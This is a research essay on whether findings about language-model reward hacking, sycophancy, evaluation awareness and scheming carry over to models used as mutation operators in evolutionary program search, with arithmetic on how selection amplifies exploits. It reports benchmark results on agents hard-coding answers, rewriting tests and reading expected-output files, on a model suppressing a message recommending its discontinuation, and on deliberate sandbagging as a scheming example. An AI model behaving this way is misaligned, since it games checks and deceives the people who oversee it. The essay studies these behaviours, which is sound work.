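# Do findings about language-model propensities apply when the model is only a mutation operator?

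## What does a language model do when it serves as a mutation operator?

Evolutionary search methods improve a population of candidate solutions by making altered copies of the better ones, scoring the copies, and building the next round from those that score well. Genetic programming applies this process to computer programs. For decades the alterations came from hand-written rules, such as swapping two parts of a formula. Good rules are hard to write because they depend on the problem. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) replaced the rules with a large language model. Their system, FunSearch, found new results in combinatorics. Google DeepMind, the company behind FunSearch, followed it with AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented the new system in *AlphaEvolve* as a more general successor.

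In an evolutionary search, the mutation operator turns an existing candidate into a changed one. A separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores each new candidate, and a selection rule uses the scores to determine which candidates are kept and changed further. A language model serving as the mutation operator (the proposer, for short) therefore writes code but doesn't decide what happens to it. Researchers in AI safety have found many ways that language models tend to behave in conversation and on long tasks: some models cheat on tests, flatter their users, recognise when they are being tested, or hide what they are doing. Whether these findings hold for a model that only proposes edits is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how the search loop is set up.

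In the general definition from *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a variation operator *g* takes a set of parents *X* and returns a random child *x*, written *x* ~ *g*(*X*), so the parents induce a probability distribution over possible children. The operation is called mutation when there is one parent and crossover when there are several. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve usually show the model more than one program at a time, which combines elements of both, but "mutation operator" is used loosely for either. When *g* is a language model, the distribution depends on the model's weights and on the prompt. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), a mathematician's account of using AlphaEvolve, describes the prompt as defining a "proposal distribution" over edits.

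### Two rounds of the loop

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's loop in pseudocode. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. The model responds with a diff, which lists passages to replace and their replacements. The system applies the diff to the parent to produce a child program. The evaluator runs the child, and the system adds it to the database with its results.

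The system can select among programs when it adds a child to the database, when it chooses the next parents, and when it deletes stored programs. FunSearch rejects a new program only if it crashes, runs too long or returns invalid output. It uses scores later, to choose parents and to regularly delete the worst-performing groups of programs. In AlphaEvolve, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs near the top of the ranking return to the database. Neither system trains the model during the search. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change, and any progress accumulates in the database.

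For example, one standard test problem is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. One starting program, JustinTX's *shinka-backup / tests /circle.py*, puts a large circle in the centre and a ring of eight around it. Suppose a program like this scores 1.0.

In the first round, the prompt contains this program, its score and a request for an improvement. Suppose the model returns a diff that replaces the rings with five rows of five circles, each of radius 0.1, and places the last circle in a gap between four neighbours. The largest circle that fits there has a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041. The evaluator runs the program, checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and adds up the radii to get 25 × 0.1 + 0.041 = 2.541. The child program enters the database with a much higher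 score than its parent.

In the second round, the grid program is the parent and the old program appears beside it as a weaker example. Suppose the model writes two proposals this time. One multiplies every radius by 1.01. This would raise the sum to 2.567, but circles that touched before now overlap, so the evaluator rejects the program. The other passes the grid to a numerical optimiser, which shifts the centres and radii until it finds no further gain and reaches, say, 2.60. That program becomes a likely parent for round three.

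Real runs continue in the same way. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source framework with a similar loop, set a new record on the same problem with only 150 samples from its models. Its winning program lays out the circles along a spiral, refines them with gradients, and uses simulated annealing (random moves that grow more cautious over time) to escape poor arrangements.

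### What the model sees in FunSearch and in AlphaEvolve

FunSearch gives the model a short prompt built from two earlier versions of one function. The system draws the two versions, sorts them by score with the weaker one first, and gives them names that end in v0 and v1. Below them it adds the header of a v2 with an empty body for the model to fill in. The user may add comments or helper functions, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the essential input as the two functions inside the outline of a program. Users can write that fixed outline themselves, so that the search changes only the critical logic.

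FunSearch chooses the two functions by a procedure that matters for later arguments. It splits the population into separate groups, or islands, and every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster. FunSearch picks cluster *i*, whose score is *s*ᵢ, with probability

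*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*).

The smaller *T* is, the more often FunSearch chooses the best clusters. *T* falls as programs are added to the island and then resets to its starting value, so the search alternates between exploring and exploiting. Within the chosen cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen, so FunSearch selects for shortness even when the evaluator doesn't score length.

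AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more. The example printed by Novikov and colleagues contains an instruction to act as an expert software developer, earlier programs with their scores, the current program with its own scores, and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, papers in PDF form, or the output of earlier programs, and a language model can write further instructions, which evolve in a separate database. In the printed example, the model writes a paragraph on why its changes should help, then gives the diff. The evaluator runs the changed program to score it, and the paragraph doesn't affect the score. A language model can still contribute to the scores, because users can have a separate model call grade qualities that are hard to assess with code, such as simplicity.

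Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, reprint the comparison of the two systems that Novikov and colleagues drew up:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | a single function, up to 10–20 lines | an entire code file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluation | fast: at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
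| Samples from the model | millions | thousands suffice |
| Choice of model | small models; no benefit from larger ones | benefits from the strongest models |
| Context in the prompt | minimal: only previous solutions | rich context and feedback |
| Objective | one metric | can optimise several at once |

The table summarises typical use. It is not a controlled comparison, because the model, the prompt and the tasks all changed between 2023 and 2025. The original FunSearch paper also qualifies its claims a little more than the table does. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples, chose a fast model over a better one, and found their results "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM", provided the model had been trained on enough code. For AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues removed components one at a time. On a matrix multiplication problem, performance fell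 clearly when they used only a small model, and it also fell when they removed the problem-specific context from the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues found that the value of a strong model depends on the problem. On an easy inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

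### Four propensities

A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way in a given context, as distinct from whether it can. Four propensities come up most often in arguments about AI safety.

Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that defeats what the score was meant to measure. If the circle-packing evaluator checked that each circle lies inside the square but didn't check for overlaps, a program could stack 26 circles of radius 0.5 on the same spot and score 13, about five times the record. The definition does not require intent, so a program can hack a score by accident. Bérczi encountered a real case in which early ranking functions, meant to measure how complicated a geometric object is, exploited a counter that tracked how long the process had been running.

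Sycophancy is fitting an answer to what the reader seems to want or believe, at the cost of accuracy. A model is sycophantic if it names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but agrees with a user who is sure that it is Sydney. This behaviour requires a reader, or at least some sign in the prompt of what a reader would like to hear.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. For example, a model might remark halfway through a programming task that the customer records look artificial and that the task is probably a test. This kind of situational awareness, knowledge of being tested, is called evaluation awareness.

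Scheming means pursuing one's own aim while hiding it from the people in charge. A scheming model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills so that its developers release it, and tell them that it did its best. Scheming requires a persistent aim and some idea of who is watching, so it is the most demanding of the four and seems the hardest to do when the prompt contains two functions and an empty header.

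### Does selection make the model's tendencies irrelevant?

One position holds that selection determines the outcome and the model's intent doesn't matter, because the evaluator receives only the program. If two models write the same code, one by mistake and the other as part of a plan, the two programs get the same score and the same chance of being chosen for further mutation. A frozen model keeps no memory of earlier rounds, so it could carry a plan from one edit to the next only through the code and text that the database returns. Edits that sacrifice score for some other purpose are less likely to be selected than edits that don't, and once any proposal happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator, selection favors programs that exploit it.

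Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model in FunSearch "does not use much context about the problem", and they prefer to see it as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. Bérczi writes that "AlphaEvolve optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", meaning the evaluator, and he spent more time on the test cases and scoring rules than on the model. On this view, anyone worried about what will evolve should examine the evaluator rather than the model's propensities.

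The rival position starts from the sampling step, *x* ~ *g*(*X*). Selection can only choose among the children that the model generates, and a program with negligible probability under the model never reaches the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this. FunSearch tended to find symmetric solutions, which they attribute partly to the solutions' brevity and partly to language models' bias towards code that resembles human code. Traditional genetic programming lacks this bias. When many programs score alike, the model's tendencies determine which ones appear.

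The fall in sample numbers strengthens this second argument. Suppose a model writes a certain exploit once in 100,000 proposals. A million samples would contain about ten instances, and one is enough for selection to act on. With only 150 samples per run, the exploit would appear in about one run in 670, whereas a model that wrote it a hundred times as often would produce it in about one run in seven. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, supply evidence that winning programs in modern runs also come from few edits. They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four frameworks and five models, and traced each winning program back to its starting point. The median chain was six edits long on mathematical problems and four on competitive programming, so each edit accounts for a large part of the result. About 30% of the lines that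 models added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. That looks like a model repeating its usual proposals after the search has discarded them, but the most common type of edit was tuning constants, and changing a number back and forth would leave the same trace.

The two positions describe the same mechanism but differ over how far the score constrains what the model supplies. The first position is hard to fault when a trait lowers the score and the search has a million samples. It hardly applies to a trait that leaves the score unchanged, because selection neither favors nor removes that trait.

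Both positions also assume that the proposer sees only a narrow context, but narrowness is a matter of degree. Even in a FunSearch prompt, the labels v0, v1 and v2 show that the programs are a series of attempts. The circle-packing program that JustinTX posted includes a comment that "evolution will improve this". In the small reimplementation by alfredclwong (2025), the prompt asks for improvements "in order to score highly on a task" and introduces the other programs as previous attempts. AlphaEvolve's users describe their problem in writing, which helps the model understand what they intend, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), and they can attach papers and past results. The context is wider still for proposers that keep training during the search, and for agents with tools, which can open files that no prompt contained.

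## What do propensity findings measure, and what does a mutation prompt leave out?

How much the width of the context matters depends on what a propensity finding is. Researchers put a model in one kind of situation many times and count the runs in which it behaves in a certain way. The result is a conditional rate,

*P*(behaviour | model, prompt, tools, incentives),

which has no definite value until someone specifies everything to the right of the bar. "This model cheats on 2% of tasks" is shorthand for a claim about particular tasks, with particular tools, under a particular prompt.

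Propensities need different mathematics from capabilities. Extra capability shouldn't make a model worse at a task, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, a coding assistant might delete files if it has too little caution, or ask permission for every line if it has too much. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore models success as likely only when the propensity lies within an "ideal band".

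### Counting cheats on 154 programming problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking built from 154 hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a public collection of contest programming problems. For each problem, an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) has ten minutes in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests. The agent can open and change all of these files. It can solve the problem, but it can also copy the expected outputs into its code, write a solution that reads them from the test file, or rewrite the tests.

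The benchmark has three ways to detect cheating. Gabor and colleagues hold back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent, because a solution that memorises the visible cases should fail the hidden ones. They check for edits to the test files. They also ask language models to read the final code and judge whether it cheats. A human reviewer then settles the flagged cases. For the coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all running 2025 models, the results were:

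| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified tests, 145 clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

On the ambiguous problems, the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement, so an honest solution often can't pass. Nine problems is a small sample, and 44.4% is only four of them. Still, the gap between the first and last rows is too large to ignore, and the models are the same in both. The rate also depends on whether the behaviour is defined to include heuristic solutions, such as one that handles small inputs properly but always returns 0 for large ones. Claude Code's rate on clear problems is about 2% without such solutions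 and 23% with them.

Gabor and colleagues also ran a wider range of models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro, under one common set-up. Reward hacking showed no significant trend with release date overall, but it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, and they recorded none by Sonnet 4.5. They add that stronger models solve more of a fixed set of problems honestly, so these models may still cheat on harder tasks. The ranking of the models also depended on the type of problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a notably high rate on the clear problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on the ambiguous ones.

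The detection results also matter for evolutionary search, because a search selects programs only on what its evaluator checks. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of them were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. In three other cases, a heuristic from Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones. Of Claude Code's three hard-coded solutions to clear problems, at least two failed even the visible tests. An evaluator that requires every test to pass would discard those programs, so a model can attempt hacks more often than it produces hacks that a search would keep.

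### How far the rates move

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the unit tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the task description. A test might require a function for recognising primes to reject 7. A solution that follows the description can't pass, so any pass counts as cheating. The easier tasks come from LiveCodeBench and the harder ones from SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real software projects.

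Small changes to the prompt greatly changed how often models cheated. On one version of the LiveCodeBench set, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under a loose prompt but only 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect the models' performance on the original, solvable tasks, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the change in cheating.

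Zhong and colleagues varied other conditions on the SWE-bench set. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. When models could flag a task for human attention and quit, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

With tools, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time on the altered LiveCodeBench problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. On EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, the rates were 44% and 33%. In the EvilGenie paper, Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench may also explain part of the difference.

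Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied context more systematically. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could act against what people wanted. A model serving as an office assistant, for instance, could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of these environments independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic regression, which is equivalent to

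log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂),

where *p* is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, *b* is a baseline for a given model in a given environment, and *c*ᵢ is the contribution of feature *F*ᵢ. Each feature multiplies the odds. A feature that doubles the odds takes a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

Four features had the largest effects: a goal stated in the system prompt, a conflict between the AI's goal and those of the people around it, an explicit instruction against unwanted actions, and an instruction about how independently to act. When stated goals and goal conflicts had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve anything had little influence. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to salient parts of the story than to consequences,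 though they concede that their cues about consequences were subtle.

The raw counts vary even more than the fitted effects. GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 5,309 samples from ten of the environments. In the eleventh, where the model compiles a security review that should flag an incorrect automated decision, the rate was 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some of this may be confusion rather than defiance, and they warn against reading much into absolute rates. Their first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they modified the environments until some appeared. They tested these modifications on randomly chosen combinations of features and models, which helps avoid bias in the comparisons between features but doesn't make the environments typical.

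### The same weights in different scaffolds

A scaffold is everything around the model that determines what it reads and what happens to its output: instructions, memory, tools and the order of calls. A mutation loop is a scaffold. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffold and *C* is the context of use. Two systems with the same *M* can behave differently, and a test of *M* alone can't detect that difference.

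They tested this with three models and four scaffolds: a plain chatbot, one that asks clarifying questions first, one that presents a plan for confirmation, and one that prompts the model to help users check its answer. Coders who didn't know which scaffold was used rated 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how well the answer supported checking. The last scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under every scaffold, and Llama 4 Scout changed little. This difference between models is more useful than Claude's improvement alone, which is unsurprising because the scaffold asked for help with checking. The study measured none of the four propensities, so it supports the general point about scaffolds but provides no evidence about rates of cheating or scheming.

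*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did measure one of the four, sycophancy, along with bias, truthfulness and excessive refusal. It tested six models in 60,112 scored trials, either directly or inside one of three scaffolds. A scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents each shifted the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and merges the answers. It lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points. Under map-reduce, sycophancy rose by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and fell by 18.8 points in Llama 4.

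The cause seems to be that map-reduce dropped the multiple-choice options from the calls that worked on the question, which turned closed questions into open ones. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the question format shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, though the two formats also used different scoring methods. A mutation loop removes far more of the original situation than a list of options. But two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average, so a new scaffold doesn't always make an old measurement useless.

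### What the two kinds of prompt supply

The table below compares the main components of propensity experiments with the prompts of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, as their developers describe them. It covers only typical use, because users of either system can add text that would change the entries.

| Propensity | Ingredient in the experiments | FunSearch-style prompt | AlphaEvolve-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
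| Reward hacking | A visible test | No; only earlier functions in order of score | Scores always; the evaluator's code only if the file or the user's notes include it |
| Reward hacking | Feedback on failed attempts | Indirect, through the choice of examples | Yes: scores, and sometimes program output |
| Reward hacking | Tools for editing files | No | No; the model returns a diff |
| Sycophancy | A user with an opinion | No, unless a comment expresses one | Possible, in the problem description or attached papers |
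| Situational awareness | Cues of being tested | Only version labels that suggest repeated attempts | Scores and a request for improvement |
| Scheming | A goal in conflict with the developer's | No | Not normally |
| Scheming | Memory of earlier steps | Only through stored code | Through stored code and evolving instructions |
| Scheming | Tools for acting on a plan | No | No |

FunSearch's prompt contains almost nothing on the list. AlphaEvolve's contains most of what the reward hacking experiments used, and it can also include a user's opinion. The entry for cues of being tested needs care because a model that sees scores in its prompt can tell that its code will be graded without suspecting that the whole task is a safety test. Studies of evaluation awareness look for that suspicion.

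### Does a missing ingredient make a finding irrelevant?

A propensity finding doesn't directly apply when the mutation prompt leaves out something the behaviour requires. Zhong and colleagues found that editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of Claude models' cheating on one version of the SWE-bench tasks. In FunSearch, the model can only fill in the body of a function, so it can't edit a test file and the finding doesn't directly apply. Findings about deference to someone's opinion likewise don't directly apply when the prompt contains no opinion.

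Many ingredients only make a behaviour more likely, so removing one lowers the rate without bringing it to zero. In the regression of Järviniemi and colleagues, removing a feature that multiplies the odds by four would reduce a rate of 50% to 20%, and a rate of 1% to about 0.25%. At 0.25%, a search that draws thousands of proposals would still produce several instances. Similarly, *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports scheming rates of 74–81% when agents had a long-term goal and 22–32% when they had no goal, pressure or hints. The lower range is probably too high, because the study kept only scenarios in which some model had already schemed, and the accuracy figures for its automated judge imply that the judge flagged every transcript in the human-checked sample.

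The clearest counterexample comes from reward hacking. The 92% rate for GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench came from a set-up with no tools, workplace story, threat or conflicting goal. The model received a function signature and the tests, submitted code, and read which tests had failed. Of all the experiments here, this loop is the closest to a mutation prompt, particularly one into which a user has pasted the evaluator's code. However, its tasks had no honest solution, whereas a search usually begins with many honest improvements available. The resemblance may grow late in a run, once those improvements become scarce.

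A condition that a propensity depends on can be missing from the mutation prompt but present elsewhere in the system. The model that proposes mutations has no tools, for example, but the evaluator runs whatever code the model writes. Gabor and colleagues looked for hacks that included solutions that open the file of expected answers while running. For this hack to work, the file must be readable and the model must have some idea of its name, but the model doesn't have to open the file itself. A list of conditions missing from the prompt also doesn't cover tendencies that appear only when a prompt looks like code.

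### Can a measured rate carry over unchanged?

Claude Code's 2.1% hard-coding rate in EvilGenie does not imply 21 hard-coded solutions in 1,000 mutations, because the units differ. An EvilGenie run is a session of up to ten minutes in which the agent can edit and test its code repeatedly, while a mutation is a single response. The rate for mutations could be lower, because the proposer may never see a test. It could also be higher, because the request for high scores in alfredclwong's reimplementation is closer to the loose wording that Zhong and colleagues tested than to the strict wording.

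No single correction factor would fix this, because the same change of scaffold moved two models in opposite directions in Gringras's sycophancy trials. The regression doesn't help with absolute rates either, because its baseline *b* comes from data for each pair of model and environment, and none of the 11 environments was a mutation loop. Even within those environments, the regression missed much of what was predictable. For a handful of pairs, Järviniemi and colleagues compared it with the best possible prediction from the same features. A version with extra, environment-specific features captured roughly half of what was predictable on average, and the standard version often captured much less.

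Findings about the direction in which behaviour shifts are more likely to carry over to a mutation operator than findings about its level. Explicit instructions against unwanted behaviour reduced it across many models and environments, and strict wording also reduced cheating in a bare coding loop. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports that, for six families of models, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it. The models' prompts deliberately pushed the propensity up or down, which probably made it easier to detect than a tendency a model shows unprompted.

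Unlike the prompts in these experiments, a search's prompts contain programs from earlier rounds. If one of those programs already special-cases a test, the next prompt presents the special case as a successful example. The rate at which a model invents a hack when its prompt contains none is separate from the rate at which it copies or extends a hack in the prompt. EvilGenie starts each run from a template, and ImpossibleBench starts from a function signature or an existing software project, so both mainly estimate the rate of invention.

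## What can selection do to a tendency of the proposer?

Once a model has invented a trait, such as a hack, selection raises or lowers the trait's share among the surviving programs. The size of this change can be calculated with simple algebra, assuming that the model's rates stay fixed during the search, that children inherit the trait from their parents, and that each proposal is an independent draw. Real searches depart from these assumptions, sometimes by enough to change the result.

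### One round of selection

Suppose a fraction *p* of proposals has the trait. Proposals with the trait survive with probability *a*, and proposals without it survive with probability *b*. The fraction of survivors with the trait is then

*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the share with the trait divided by the share without it:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = (*a*/*b*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

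Each round of selection multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*. In terms of Bayes' theorem, *p* is like the prior and *a*/*b* is like the likelihood ratio. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) treats natural selection and Bayesian updating as cases of the same mathematics.

For example, take again the circle-packing evaluator that doesn't check for overlaps. Suppose the model writes 10,000 programs, and 1% of them stack their circles on one spot. If half of the stacking programs survive but only 5% of the others do, *a*/*b* is 10. The survivors include 50 stacking programs and 495 honest ones, so the exploit has risen from 1% to 9%. If children inherit it, later rounds multiply the odds again:

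| *a*/*b* | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

If *p* is 0, it stays at 0 however large *a*/*b* is.

For traits that score well, this arithmetic suggests that selection matters more than the model. A second model that writes the exploit a hundredth as often, in 0.01% of proposals, would reach 91% after five rounds instead of three. But a prompt can shift the odds as much as several rounds of selection. The looser wording in ImpossibleBench multiplied GPT-5's odds of cheating by about 1,000, equal to three rounds at *a*/*b* = 10.

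In FunSearch, the rule for choosing clusters determines the strength of selection. A cluster that scores *d* more than another is exp(*d*/*T*) times as likely to supply an example for the prompt, or about ten times as likely when *d* is 2.3*T*. Selection for the same exploit is therefore stronger when *T* is lower. If a search keeps one proposal in 100, one round of selection can make a trait at most 100 times as common among the survivors as it was among the proposals. Similar reasoning limits how far selection can inflate an average score, whichever model writes the programs.

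The rise from 9% to 91% depends on inheritance. AlphaEvolve's diffs leave much of the file alone, so a child keeps any trait that the diff doesn't touch. FunSearch's model writes each function body from scratch, so inheritance is partly a tendency of the model: a trait persists only if the model reproduces it from the examples in the prompt. If the model never copied the exploit, every round would start again from 1% and the exploit's share among survivors would stay at 9%.

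### Will the trait appear at all?

A single proposal lacks the trait with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent proposals all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that it appears somewhere in the run is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Rate per proposal | 150 samples | 1,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 14% | 63% | almost certain |
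| 0.001% | 0.15% | 1% | almost certain |

In a search with 1,000 samples, the model's propensity can determine whether the trait appears at all. With a million samples, all three rates lead to the same result. A propensity therefore matters least in very long searches for traits that score well.

Selection may discard the only instance of a trait. If *a* is the probability that an instance survives, the probability that a proposal both has the trait and survives is *pa*, which replaces *p* in the calculation. If *p* is 0.1% and one instance in ten survives, the chance of a surviving instance in 1,000 samples is about 10%, rather than the 63% in the table. But users usually take the highest-scoring program from a run, so a single late instance of an exploit can become the final result without spreading through the database.

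Assuming independent draws can also mislead. Suppose the model always writes the exploit when it edits one kind of parent, which makes up 1% of programs, and never writes it otherwise. The average rate is then 1%. If 1,000 proposals come from ten parents, the exploit has about a 10% chance of appearing, but the formula gives near certainty. Propensities do cluster in this way. For example, GPT-5's unsanctioned behaviour was concentrated in just one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated workplaces.

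### When two improvements compete

An exploit usually competes with honest changes that also raise the score. Biologists have studied a similar problem, in which two beneficial mutations are possible and the more beneficial one arises less often. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, argued that when evolution has to wait for a new variant, a bias in which variants arise can steer it even under strong selection. The traditional view, which goes back to the geneticists R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, is that mutation can't push evolution in a direction that selection opposes, because mutation rates are tiny compared with the strength of selection. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus argued that this reasoning assumes the variants already exist in the population.

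Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, reports simulations of their model. A uniform population could evolve in either of two directions. One mutation had a selection coefficient (its proportional advantage in reproduction) of 0.02 and the other had 0.01, but the weaker one arose up to 1,000 times as often. In populations of 100 or 1,000, the results closely followed

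*P*₂/*P*₁ = (*u*₂/*u*₁) × (*s*₂/*s*₁),

where *P* is the chance that a mutation takes over the population, *u* is the rate at which it arises, and *s* is its selection coefficient. A mutation that arose 16 times as often but had half the advantage took over about eight times as often. Varying the strength of selection 200-fold left this ratio unchanged. A new beneficial mutation escapes chance extinction with a probability of about 2*s*, so making both mutations more beneficial helps them equally.

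The bias had essentially no effect when both variants were already present at a frequency of just 0.5%. Stoltzfus compares the two situations to restaurants. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes the cherry. At a sushi conveyor belt, customers accept or refuse each dish as it passes, so someone who prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon if salmon passes five times as often.

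The number of samples in a program search can determine whether selection has both a genuine improvement and a higher-scoring exploit to compare. Suppose the model writes an improvement once in 20 proposals and the exploit once in 1,000. If the search starts building on an improvement within 50 proposals, there is only about a 5% chance that the exploit has appeared by then. If the database has accumulated 100,000 proposals first, it has received about 100 copies of the exploit, and selection can compare the two directly. A database may also keep programs that the search has passed over, so the search can return to them later, whereas a biological mutation that dies out has to arise again.

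Experiments that change the mutations themselves provide the most direct biological evidence. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews one that exposed 192 lines of the bacterium *E. coli* to increasing doses of an antibiotic. Some lines descended from strains with unusual patterns of mutation, and the resistance mutations that evolved tended to match the parent strain's pattern. The review also describes the experiment in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built*, in which one strain of another bacterium adapted to the loss of movement through the same mutation more than 95% of the time. The experimenters removed the hotspot, a site that mutates unusually often, by altering the DNA without altering the protein it encodes. The strain then adapted through other mutations. Adding the hotspot to a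 second strain made that strain adapt mainly through the original mutation.

A third experiment in the review separates the effects of mutation and selection. In 284 bacterial cultures that evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin, measured mutation rates varied 30-fold, but estimated chances of survival varied only about twofold. The frequency of each resistance mutation roughly followed its mutation rate, and the two most common were of middling benefit. Whichever factor varies more explains more of the outcome. In a program search, likewise, if the rates at which a model writes different improvements vary 1,000-fold and their chances of selection vary tenfold, the model's rates will explain most of the differences in which improvement the search adopts first.

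Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, measured mutation's influence outside such experiments by comparing the rates of different DNA changes with their frequency among thousands of changes linked to adaptation. They assumed that frequency is proportional to the mutation rate raised to a power β, where 0 means no influence and 1 means a proportional influence. They estimated β at 1.05 for yeast, 0.98 for *E. coli* and 0.85 for the tuberculosis bacterium. The yeast and *E. coli* data probably include some mutations that spread only because they accompanied a beneficial one, which would exaggerate the role of mutation, but the team used simulations to check how much this mattered. In other simulations, β fell from about 1 to 0 as the supply of mutations grew and more of them competed at once.

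Some biologists think these conditions are uncommon. Svensson and Berger (2019), in *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*, found little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptation, though they accept that it can interact with selection in small populations with little existing variation. Cano, Couce and colleagues responded to a later version of this criticism in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*. They deny that mutation bias influences adaptation only when populations are small or selection is weak. They also think it is a mistake to picture mutation overpowering selection, because mutation introduces some of the possible variants and selection then acts on the variants that exist.

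Much of this dispute is about how often natural populations depend on new mutations, which is hard to observe. In a program search, anyone with the logs can count how often the model proposed each kind of improvement before the search adopted one. The two sides largely agree that bias matters more when new variants are scarce, which is the part of the debate relevant to short searches.

The balance between honest improvements and exploits can also shift during a run. *E. coli* has a bias towards one class of mutations, and Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) explain in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* that beneficial mutations run out fastest in that class. In a program search, the improvements that a model proposes most readily should also run out first. If honest improvements make up 5% of proposals at the start and exploits 0.01%, the ratio is 500 to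 1. If honest improvements later fall to 0.05%, the ratio drops to 5 to 1, even though the model writes exploits no more often than before. Switching to a model with different habits might make honest improvements more common again.

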